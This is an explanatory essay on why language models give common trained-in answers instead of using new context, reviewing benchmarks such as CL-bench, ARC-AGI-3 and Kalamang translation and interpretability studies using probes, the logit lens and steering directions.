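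*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three groups of tasks, with images as well as text, to try to locate such failures. Some tasks only require the model to find information, such as a route on a transit map. Others require it to apply a method it already knows to new figures, such as calculating a company's return on equity from a recent financial report. In the rest, it has to learn something new, such as the conclusion that a medical paper's data support. The best of six models scored only 0.28 out of 1 overall. InternVL3.5-30B did best at finding information and at learning something new, while Qwen3.5-Plus did best at applying known methods to new figures. This suggests that the abilities are partly separate, but the groups also differ in subject and scoring, which may affect how well each model does on them.

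### One missed requirement

If an answer has to meet 17 requirements, and a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each one, it will meet all of them only 42 per cent of the time (0.95^17). A model can therefore score low on CL-bench even when its answers meet most of the requirements.

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how close a model came to solving the tasks it failed. In their run, GPT-5.1 met 76 per cent of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6 per cent of the tasks. If the missed requirements had been spread at random, it would have solved about 1 per cent of the tasks with 17 requirements, so the misses must be concentrated in certain tasks. The model failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, and passing all of those would raise its score to about 37 per cent.

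In three quarters of these near misses, the model missed a local rule about the form or procedure of the answer rather than a fact. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a model must find anomalies in a stream of events. The context requires the log to contain an exact warning phrase if a reserved event number is missing. A model that notices the missing number but reports it in its own words fails the task.

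Only 23 per cent of such rules could be inferred from the user's question alone, but more than 95 per cent could be traced to the context. So the graders were checking for things that the model had been given.

Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the requirements it could find in the context, write an answer using the list, check the answer against each item and fix it. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6 to 28.1 per cent, and the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B rose by similar amounts. Lists taken from other tasks lowered the score, and general self-criticism with the same amount of computation didn't help, so the improvement came from having the right list rather than from extra computation.

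The lists covered 94 per cent of the relevant requirements, so GPT-5.1 could find nearly all the local rules when told to look for them. Yet it often missed them when answering normally, and it failed more than 70 per cent of the tasks even with a list to work from. Writing a log entry in the usual way instead of the prescribed one looks like a mild version of falling back on a common answer, but the model may also have lost track of one rule among many.

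Strict scoring also makes the grader's errors more important. GPT-5.1 graded all the answers on CL-bench, and when people checked 100 of its judgements, they agreed with more than 90 per cent of them. If nearly a tenth of the judgements were wrong, the error would be large relative to a score of 24 per cent, and it could raise or lower that score.

### Invented commands and rare languages

One context in CL-bench describes the commands of a fictional drone delivery system, which work like a tiny programming language. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with the command force_launch_override(), which is not in the documentation. The model is supposed to refuse and offer a safe sequence of only documented commands.

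Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the invented command because it didn't exist, so it had clearly consulted the documentation. A model relying on general programming knowledge might have accepted the command, because it sounds plausible. But Gemini failed to put together a complete program from the commands it had just read about. Its alternative left out the documented command for requesting airspace, which is legally required in this fictional system. It also didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination, although the user had given both. It met two of the four requirements.

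Rare human languages allow a similar test, because a grammar book can supply what the training text lacks. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a Kalamang grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct translation. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

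*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2025) separated the explanations in a Kalamang grammar book from its example sentences and found that almost all of the book's benefit to translation came from the examples. A model can translate fairly well by matching words and phrases to similar ones in the examples, without learning the grammar rules. To show that it has learned a rule, it would have to produce a form that follows from the rule and appears in none of the examples.

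This doesn't mean that models can't use grammatical rules. The translation score rewards getting most of the letters right, so a model could apply a rule about word endings correctly and gain very little. CL-bench has the opposite problem, because one wrong ending can make a whole task count as failed. Neither score directly shows which rules the model learned.

### When the prompt contradicts a remembered fact

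Long contexts make it hard to identify the competing influences on a model's answer. A simpler experiment puts one false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can repeat London from the prompt or recall Warsaw from training. In 2023, Yu and colleagues found that models were more likely to give the remembered capital if the country appeared often in the training text. The Bayesian account predicts this, because more frequent facts should have a stronger prior.

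*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) repeated the experiment with 31 open models from four families. It paired each of 218 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave about 47,000 prompts. It also tested five other kinds of fact, such as the author of a book or the sport an athlete plays.

Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often, partly because they have memorized more. When the prompt contained no false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test. If such a model repeats the false author from the prompt, it hasn't overcome a prior, because it had no remembered answer to override.

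The effect of frequency was less general than Yu and colleagues had found. It appeared clearly in 17 of the 31 models and vanished in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models may know even the rarest countries well because they trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The result could also reflect how the researchers measured frequency. They had to estimate it from a general collection of text, where frequencies may differ from those in Qwen's training data.

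After fine-tuning, models gave the remembered answer more often in some cases and less often in others. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Models | Capitals | All six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −10.0 | −12.7 |
| Ministral-3, instruction version | +41.4 | +20.9 |
| Ministral-3, reasoning version | −13.8 | −5.0 |

The two Ministral versions come from the same pre-trained models, so later training must have caused the difference between them. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning can change which answer a model falls back on. It also means a result for one model family is a poor guide to another.

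Even within one model, the balance between remembered answers and answers taken from the prompt depended on wording unrelated to the facts. Qwen3-14B's share of remembered answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence to complete that began with "Of course". In Pythia-2.8B, placing a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29 to 93 per cent. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same passage lowered that share by up to 39 points. Replacing the single false statement with a longer, coherent passage that supported it made all 31 models follow the prompt more, and it was the only change that affected them all in the same direction.

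That last result may help explain why the models in *MemoReason* so rarely gave the old fact when a whole document contained the new one. The other results are a problem for a simple Bayesian account in which the prior and the strength of the evidence are fixed numbers for each fact. The answer changed even though the remembered fact and the false statement stayed the same, so both numbers depend on the rest of the prompt.

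A remembered answer isn't always a mistake in these experiments. We want a model to accept that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final if the prompt reports it, even if the model learned that Argentina were the champions. But we also want it to resist false claims that someone has planted in a web page. A user who writes that London is the capital of Poland has probably made an error, and Warsaw is then the more helpful answer. The experiments show how models resolve conflicts between the prompt and what they learned in training, but not how often they resolve them badly. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than the best commercial ones.

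### Games without instructions

All of these tests give the model the new facts or rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a model that wins only after long trial and error gets little credit.

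When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them, but the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. These are ARC Prize's verified results, which Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

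A setup is the program that connects the model to the game and controls, for example, what record of earlier moves the model receives. The same model's scores differed by 30 points between two setups, so a low score can partly reflect the setup. The scores under 1 per cent in March may also partly reflect it, but the rise on the standard setup is too large for a better program to explain.

Some entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* show what such a program can do. One of them, Retrodict, records everything that has happened in the game. When the model proposes a rule, the rule must reproduce the recorded events before the model can use any more moves. For example, the rule that a red block always moves away from the player fails if the record shows the block staying still, however well the rule fits other games with red blocks. Another entry, Tycho, can have a second program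 build a working copy of the game from rules that have passed such tests, and plan moves in it. In July 2026, Tycho scored 100 per cent on the public demonstration games, at a cost of about $3,000. Its developers could study those games in advance, so this result is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar games than a score on hidden games would be.

It is hard to know how unfamiliar the games still were by November, because developers had eight months in which they could have trained models on similar ones. If they did, the rise shows that models can learn the useful skill of exploring new games of this kind, but not necessarily that they would do as well with something quite different.

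Models don't always improve when they can try things out. Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, a card game that takes people two to four hours, up to 30 times in a row. It gave them the rulebook, a card database and a map, and encouraged them to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve from one game to the next and stayed far below an expert human score of 20 out of 21. It is hard to tell from a final score after hours of play which decisions were bad, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 a single move can show that a rule is wrong. Epoch AI now tests recent models under a different setting, "Card ban", but did not rerun these three, so their scores are hard to compare with those of newer models.

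### Problems with no known answer

An open problem in mathematics has no known solution, so nobody has to check whether the training text contained one. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles one such problem, called the invariant subspace problem. When we turn a globe, the line through its poles stays where it is, and mathematicians call that line an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain well-behaved kind, in a certain space with infinitely many dimensions, must also keep some part of the space within itself, apart from the trivial cases of the single point zero and the whole space.

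The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a transformation that has no such part. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Although a model could have guessed the answer to a yes-or-no question, it could not have guessed the construction or copied it from anywhere.

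This was one of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. This suggests that models don't succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can be easier to find by trial and error than a general proof.

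The model can't have recalled these proofs whole, but it may have recalled the methods they use. A proof may combine known methods from fields whose specialists rarely read each other's papers, and a model trained on papers from all of those fields has an advantage. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" could describe some of this, but I don't think it can describe all of it without losing its meaning, since mathematicians also build proofs from known methods, and a long argument has to fit together at every step. By the standard of correct use in new cases, the model has shown that it understands at least the mathematics its proof relies on.

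### Many attempts and reliable checks

A model that settles famous open problems can also miss a warning phrase in a manual. Claude Fable 5 solved 88 per cent of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 per cent on the same part. Fable 5 also had the best score by a wide margin on *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of how well AI agents follow long instructions, but it solved only 36.2 per cent of the tasks.

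Long reasoning helps with some of the failures in earlier sections, but it is unlikely to explain the contrast here, because both of Fable 5's scores come from tests where models could reason at length. Reasoning longer doesn't help much if the model never returns to the sentence it overlooked. On CL-bench, raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high raised its score only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. On *HANDBOOK.md*, more effort raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by three points, made no difference to GPT-5.5's and lowered GLM 5.2's by almost three.

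The number of attempts matters more than it may seem. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof each time it tries. In 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

A model can solve an open problem even if 299 of its 300 attempts fail, so it can be wrong 99 per cent of the time and still succeed. To pass a CL-bench task, a model must meet all 17 requirements at the first attempt, so one that meets each requirement 95 per cent of the time fails most of these tasks. A list of solved problems doesn't show how many attempts failed, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the model answers a single question, however easy.

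The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a strong prior makes them less so. If a model starts every proof with the same popular method, and that method can't work, a thousand attempts are hardly better than one. Likewise, ten replies are hardly better than one if they all explain that the cowboy's horse is called Friday. The loss of variety in fine-tuning, which Karouzos and colleagues measured, should therefore make repeated attempts less useful, unless researchers find a way to make the model try different approaches.

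Making many attempts helps only if something can pick out the right one. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can do this, because it accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A step that merely looks like one in a textbook isn't enough, so Lean doesn't share the model's bias toward common answers. When a model reviews its own answer, that bias may lead it to accept the common answer for the same reason it gave it. That could be why checking against a list of specific rules helped GPT-5.1 on CL-bench, while general self-criticism didn't.

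Checkable answers can also help during training. A developer can let a model attempt huge numbers of mathematics problems and reward the attempts that pass, which trains it on what works instead of what is usual. This is much harder with the rules of a fictional legal system, where someone has to write a list of requirements for each case. This kind of training may explain some of the difference between Fable 5's two scores, but the companies publish too little about their methods for outsiders to estimate how much.

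The comparison is also less puzzling because an open problem, unlike an altered riddle, has no well-known wrong answer for a model to fall back on. The training text presents the problem as open and describes what people have tried. Success on open problems is therefore good evidence that models can go beyond their training text, but weaker evidence that they can avoid a common answer when it is wrong.

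One could test this by giving a model altered versions of famous theorems, along with a proof checker and plenty of time. If the change makes the theorem false, the old proof will no longer pass, and the model will have to work out why. But someone must first translate the altered theorem into the checker's formal language. If a model does this, it may write the famous version instead, and the checker will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

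## Whether the model holds the right answer when it gives the common one

A model that is asked about an altered theorem and proves the famous one may have missed the change, or it may have worked out what the altered version requires and produced the famous version anyway. The output is the same in both cases, but a model that missed the change has to process the question better, while one that already has the right answer only needs something to stop the prior from outweighing it.

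The pictures of five-legged animals suggested that models can have information they don't use, since a simple classifier could read the correct number of legs from inside a model that answered wrongly. Text tasks with a fixed rule make it possible to study this more closely.

### The right letters and the wrong word

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model, three tasks on which it tends to give common answers. In the counting task, it must count a row of identical letters, such as 23 m's. In the cipher task, it must decode a word in which each letter has been shifted one place in the alphabet. In the acronym task, it must join the first letters of several words, so the right answer for "Counter Affairs Trigram" is CAT.

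When the model counted letters, it was often right if the total was a multiple of ten and always wrong for most other totals. Many numbers never appeared among its answers. In a cipher task, it had to decode "jogjefm", which means "infidel". It wrote out all seven letters correctly, one per line, but then gave the word as "infield", even though it only had to put together the letters it had just written.

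Zhang and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see where the prior enters. It applies the model's output stage, which normally scores tokens only after the last layer, to an earlier layer, giving a provisional ranking of tokens at that layer. The researchers measured the prior by asking the model to guess the decoded word before it had seen the encoded one. They then compared the token ranking from that guess with the provisional ranking at each of the 32 layers, for 10,000 cipher questions. At most layers, the two rankings correlated either for nearly all the questions or for hardly any. This suggests that the prior is present at some layers and absent from others. However, the researchers counted any statistically significant correlation, and with a long list of tokens even a weak one is significant.

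Provisional answers can also mislead, because an earlier layer may hold information in a form that the output stage can't decode. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a version called the tuned lens, which first learns a translation for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the provisional answers at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33 per cent of the final answers. Later layers changed about 80 per cent of these early guesses. This pattern is consistent with a model that starts from the prior and then adds evidence, but the tuned lens could also produce it, because training adjusts each translation to match the model's final output as closely as possible. If an early layer contains little information, the best translation will produce frequent tokens whatever that layer is doing.

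Gupta and colleagues therefore ran an experiment without the lens. They took the model's internal state while it was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they inserted the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a later one. This supports the lens finding that the model first narrows down the possible answers and then chooses among them.

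Newer models often settle on a token only in their later layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of tokens in gpt-oss-20B settle in the last quarter of the layers, compared with 33 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. A common answer at an early layer is therefore a poor guide to the model's final answer.

### Telling or training the model to ignore its prior

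Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the right answers out of the model. Their simplest method was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, with slightly different wording for the cipher. They also lightly fine-tuned the model on 2,000 to 8,000 examples of each task.

| Llama 3 8B | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
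| Fine-tuned, all layers | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added instruction contains no information about how many m's there are, so the model must be able to count better than it usually does. But it may not have had the right number the first time, because the instruction could have changed how it processed the letters as well as how it chose an answer.

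Fine-tuning might also teach the model the answers. If the training examples include many rows of 43 letters, the model can learn to output 43 whenever it is in a certain internal state, even if it had no usable count before. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the test answers out of the fine-tuning data. A model that correctly answers 43 after training only on other numbers can't have learned that association from fine-tuning.

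This precaution made a large difference for probes. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a larger model's internal numbers, like the classifier that found the number of legs. Zhang and colleagues' probes did well when the examples were split at random, so that the same answers appeared in training and testing, but accuracy fell to almost zero when the test answers were new. The probes had learned to do the task themselves, so their high scores on the random split were not evidence that Llama already had the answers.

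The low score doesn't show that the information was missing either. At the start of training, the probes did about as well as guessing on the new answers, then got worse. Presumably they learned not to predict numbers that are never correct in the training data.

Fine-tuning worked on new answers, but it could have taught the model a better general method of counting or decoding. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on two tasks where the prior should matter little: multiplying three-digit numbers and writing a letter a given number of times. Accuracy rose much less. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes the influence of the prior, but multiplication may be harder to learn. After fine-tuning, the model also lost its advantage on multiples of ten and did worse on longer rows, but a newly learned method of counting could produce the same pattern. The added instruction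 is better evidence of an existing ability because it involved no training, but it barely helped with the cipher.

### Counts that don't reach the output

Probes have done better on counting in other studies. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters how many words were in lists of 3 to 15. Qwen2.5-32B counted every ten-word list of common words correctly but only 5 per cent of the eleven-word lists, for which it tended to answer 12. When the researchers supplied the first digit of the answer for an eleven-word list, the model assigned a probability of 0.885 to 2 as the second digit and 0.111 to 1, which gives log-odds of about 2.1 in favour of the wrong number.

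When a model answered wrongly, a probe could still find the true count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right about 7 per cent of the time. When the researchers left one list length out of the training data, the probe still identified it more than 70 per cent of the time for lengths of 11 to 14. It could do this because it predicted a position on a scale, where 12 falls between 11 and 13. Zhang and colleagues' probes had to produce a token, and the token for 43 can't be worked out from the tokens for 42 and 44. But after training on lists of up to 10 words, even the scale-based probe failed completely on lists of 11 to 15, placing them all at about 10.

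If a probe finds the count eleven in a model that answers twelve, it shows only that someone could work out the right count from the model's internal numbers. The model may not use them that way, so the probe doesn't establish that the model knows there are eleven words. For instance, if all the words are single tokens, a longer list makes a longer prompt, and a probe could get the count from the position of the last token even if the model doesn't use that position to count the words.

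Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, reduces this problem by varying the length of the text separately from the count. The prompts asked how many cats a passage mentions, and the passages also mentioned other animals. In Qwen3-8B, probes accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the number of cats, though they were tested on the same six counts they were trained on. The output stage gives a digit a high score when the model's internal numbers point in that digit's direction. The direction that encoded the count was nearly at right angles to every digit's direction, as one would expect of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the count did little to raise the score of the right digit.

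Garcia then tried to repair the model. Retraining only the nine directions for the digits raised accuracy from 14 to 61 per cent when the model had to choose a digit, but it didn't help when the model could write anything, and there it got no answers right. Lightly fine-tuning the attention, which changes how information moves between tokens, raised accuracy in free writing from 7 to 83 per cent. In this case, the main obstacle seems to be that the count doesn't reach the output in a usable form, rather than that a strong prior overrides it.

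Other researchers describe a correct count that a later layer suppresses. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B a list containing "apple" ten times, and it always answered 8. A probe could find the true count, but the model's provisional answer was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples. With ten apples, a block near the end of the network changed the 12 to 8, so it replaced one wrong number with another. With that block switched off, the model still answered 8 for ten apples, and it answered 16 for twelve or fifteen.

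Ait Hou and colleagues got a similar result when they reversed and halved the output of a late block in Qwen2.5-32B. This corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong, and it did almost nothing for Gemma 2 27B, which also tends to give even numbers. When they varied the strength of the block's output in Qwen, accuracy rose from 75.5 to 86.5 per cent on even numbers but fell from 65.3 to 58.1 per cent on odd ones. Asking the models to write out the items before counting them worked far better, and the three models tested this way got at least 97 per cent right.

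It isn't clear that these wrong numbers are common in the training text. Ait Hou and colleagues counted numbers in 50,000 documents from OLMo 2's training text, and the counts didn't predict the model's accuracy on lists of eight or more words. Qwen's preference for even numbers was already there after pre-training, and fine-tuning strengthened it.

### Solutions that models rarely offer

Another approach doesn't require access to the model's internals. If a puzzle has several correct solutions and a model nearly always gives the same one, researchers can add a clue that rules out that solution and see whether the model can find the others. Hou and Tang (2026) tested six open models this way in *Many Solutions, One Answer*. In their main task, the model assigns five things to five values, and a list of exclusions leaves two, four or six valid solutions.

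On puzzles with six solutions, the main models gave their least favoured solution in only 4 to 10 per cent of replies. When added facts left that solution as the only valid one, they gave it 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Showing a model its own earlier answer made it 15 to 33 percentage points more likely to repeat that answer, but had almost no effect on whether it could follow a clue to a different one.

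A clue also makes the puzzle easier, so this doesn't show that the model had considered the rare solution when it answered freely. Hou and Tang acknowledge this and offer some evidence that doesn't depend on clues. When the prompt listed the possible values in reverse order, many answers changed to a different solution. The favourite was often the first solution that would be found by an orderly search starting with the thing that has the fewest options left. Telling the models to choose at random hardly increased the variety of their answers, but shuffling the puzzle increased it a great deal.

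The models' favourite solutions here come largely from the order of the search, and every solution is correct, so this isn't a case of a common answer overriding a right one. In an altered riddle, the changed word acts like a clue in a puzzle and leaves only the literal answer, yet models often miss that answer. They apparently find it easier to reach rare solutions to a puzzle with no famous version than to answer an altered riddle. The results were also less consistent on planning tasks. For meeting times, only three of the six models could be shown to reach their less favoured solutions about as reliably as their favourite.

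### Switching between the prompt and memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a part of the model that controls whether it accepts a false statement in the prompt, such as one naming London as the capital of France, or answers from memory. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions such as "Ignore the context", and then searched for a single direction, u, whose value at layer 16 determined which answer the model gave. To set that value to c, they replaced the internal numbers h with

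h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

This replaces whatever h contains along u with a fixed amount and leaves everything else unchanged. With c = 6 the model tends to follow the prompt, and with c = −6 it tends to follow its memory. Setting c this way, without any written instruction, produced both the right prompt answer and the right remembered answer for 83 per cent of the questions. The same direction worked for 73 per cent in the version of the model without the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning hadn't created the switch. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

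The model can evidently produce either answer, but it may not hold both at once. The choice between answering from the prompt and answering from memory seems to form by layer 16, while layer 24 appears to be crucial for retrieving the answer from the chosen source. If so, a model that answers London may never have retrieved Paris.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the output of Pythia 410M, a very small model, moves closer to the overall frequencies of tokens as the model becomes less certain. Some neurons in the last layer help control this by changing each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Adding a × ln f to the score of a token with frequency f multiplies its odds by f^a. With a = 0.5, a token that is 100 times as frequent as another becomes 10 times as likely relative to it as it was before.

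One of these neurons brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely, which implies that the model otherwise predicts them even more often than their frequency warrants. More recent work has found frequency effects in other parts of models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Niu and colleagues that the attention components that copy repeated text work less well for rare tokens, though copying is the same operation for every token.

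Neither discovery gives a general way to turn off the prior. Zhang and colleagues tried both on Llama 3 8B. Steering the model towards the prompt lowered its accuracy from 11.5 to 9.5 per cent on counting and from 12.8 to 3.9 per cent on acronyms. Removing the direction for token frequency raised accuracy on counting to 19.8 per cent but lowered it on acronyms to 6.7 per cent. A preference for multiples of ten when counting letters is more specific than a preference for frequent tokens, and it doesn't involve a remembered fact that conflicts with the prompt.

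### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments need access to a model's internal numbers, which the companies with the strongest models don't give to outsiders, so the evidence for those models comes mainly from their behaviour. Calderon and colleagues, who found that recent models store many facts they fail to recall, also compared open questions with multiple-choice ones. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of stored facts when a question followed the order of the original text, and 74 per cent when the question reversed it, as in asking which band first played at the Boardwalk club. When the models could choose from four answers, reversed questions were no harder, which means they could recognise answers they couldn't produce themselves.

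In models specifically trained to reason, reasoning mode recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had failed to recall without it, but only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't stored. This supports the view that reasoning mode helps with retrieval, but it provides little evidence about tasks where the model must work something out.

On such a task, the right answer can be absent from the model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions that require adding two remembered numbers. When the models answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still detectable inside them, but their sum was not. The sum was detectable 10 to 16 times as often when they answered correctly. In the wrong answers, the models had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them, so weakening a prior would not have uncovered the correct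 answer.

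## Explaining a concept and using it

A model can also retrieve a definition correctly and then fail to apply it. For example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to use it, GPT-4o produced words that don't rhyme. It seemed to recognise this when shown its own text again.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use the term "potemkin" for cases where a model explains a concept correctly but fails to use it, in a way they argue no person would. The name comes from the Potemkin villages, which had fronts with nothing behind them. We normally take a good definition as a sign that someone can use the concept, and they explain why that might not work for a model.

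### Why exams work for people

Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly, write haikus with too long a middle line, and reject correct ones. All these mistakes have the same cause, so an examiner needs only a question or two to find it. People could misunderstand haikus in countless stranger ways, such as applying the right rule except to poems about frogs, but hardly anyone does, so exams don't have to check for them.

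Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let X be all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each piece of text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that people actually have, right or wrong. Here is a small invented version for haikus:

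| Interpretation | "Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who accepts any three short lines | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Possible model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A keystone set is a minimal set of items that only people with the correct interpretation get entirely right. In the table, the definition is enough on its own, since both people who misunderstand haikus reject it. The 5-7-5 poem isn't, because someone who accepts any three short lines also gets it right.

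The model in the last row accepts the definition, so it would pass an exam that asked only for that. But it also accepts the 5-8-5 poem, which none of the people who know the definition would do. Formally, a model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in a keystone set right but its interpretation still differs from f*. Each item it gets wrong is a potemkin. An exam made for people is sure to work on models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

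A language model that can explain a concept may not be able to use it. Many dictionaries and lesson plans define a haiku, so a model may answer "What is a haiku?" correctly from its prior towards common answers alone. To judge whether a particular poem is a haiku, the model has no common answer to fall back on and has to work out the syllables from tokens.

Taken literally, the definition allows no mistakes. Someone who understands haikus but once miscounts a line no longer matches f*. So it matters how often a model makes mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues measure this with the potemkin rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly.

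### Thirty-two concepts and three uses

They tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers judged the definitions themselves. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- In classification, the model decided whether something was a true example. The poems included recent competition entries, economics PhD students supplied the games, and the passages for biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
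- In generation, it wrote an example under added conditions. For a literary technique, these might be to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- In editing, it changed a text so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. These are their potemkin rates:

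| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The classification column is on a different scale from the others. A model that guesses between yes and no is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The 0.55 therefore means about 28 per cent of the classifications were wrong. The other two columns are plain error rates, so 40 per cent of the generated examples and 40 per cent of the edits were wrong.

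The averages combine subjects with very different failure rates. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to write an example from game theory. For examples of psychological biases, no model failed more than 27 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 never failed. Each figure comes from only about ten answers per model. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

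At least one of the game theory tasks also seems to have been impossible in some form. In a symmetric game, two players who choose the same action get the same payoff. But one condition for writing such a game was that no number could appear twice in the payoff matrix, counting both players' payoffs, which no symmetric game can satisfy. This concept accounts for only seven of the 224 generated examples, so the problem hardly affects the overall rate, but it does affect the game theory rates.

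### Models that reject their own examples

A model that consistently used a 5-8-5 pattern for haikus would write incorrect ones and then accept them, while a model with no consistent definition would sometimes reject what it had just written. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept, then judge each example in a separate prompt. They doubled the share of disagreements to get a score, where 0 means the model always agreed with itself and 1 means it agreed no more often than chance.

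The overall score was 0.22, or disagreement in 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, while two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. On game theory, Claude 3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Gemini 2.0 failed all the constrained game theory tasks, yet it disagreed with only 8 per cent of its own game theory examples when judging them. The constrained tasks used different prompts, so the added conditions may have caused the failures. But the model may also have made the same mistake when writing its examples and when judging them.

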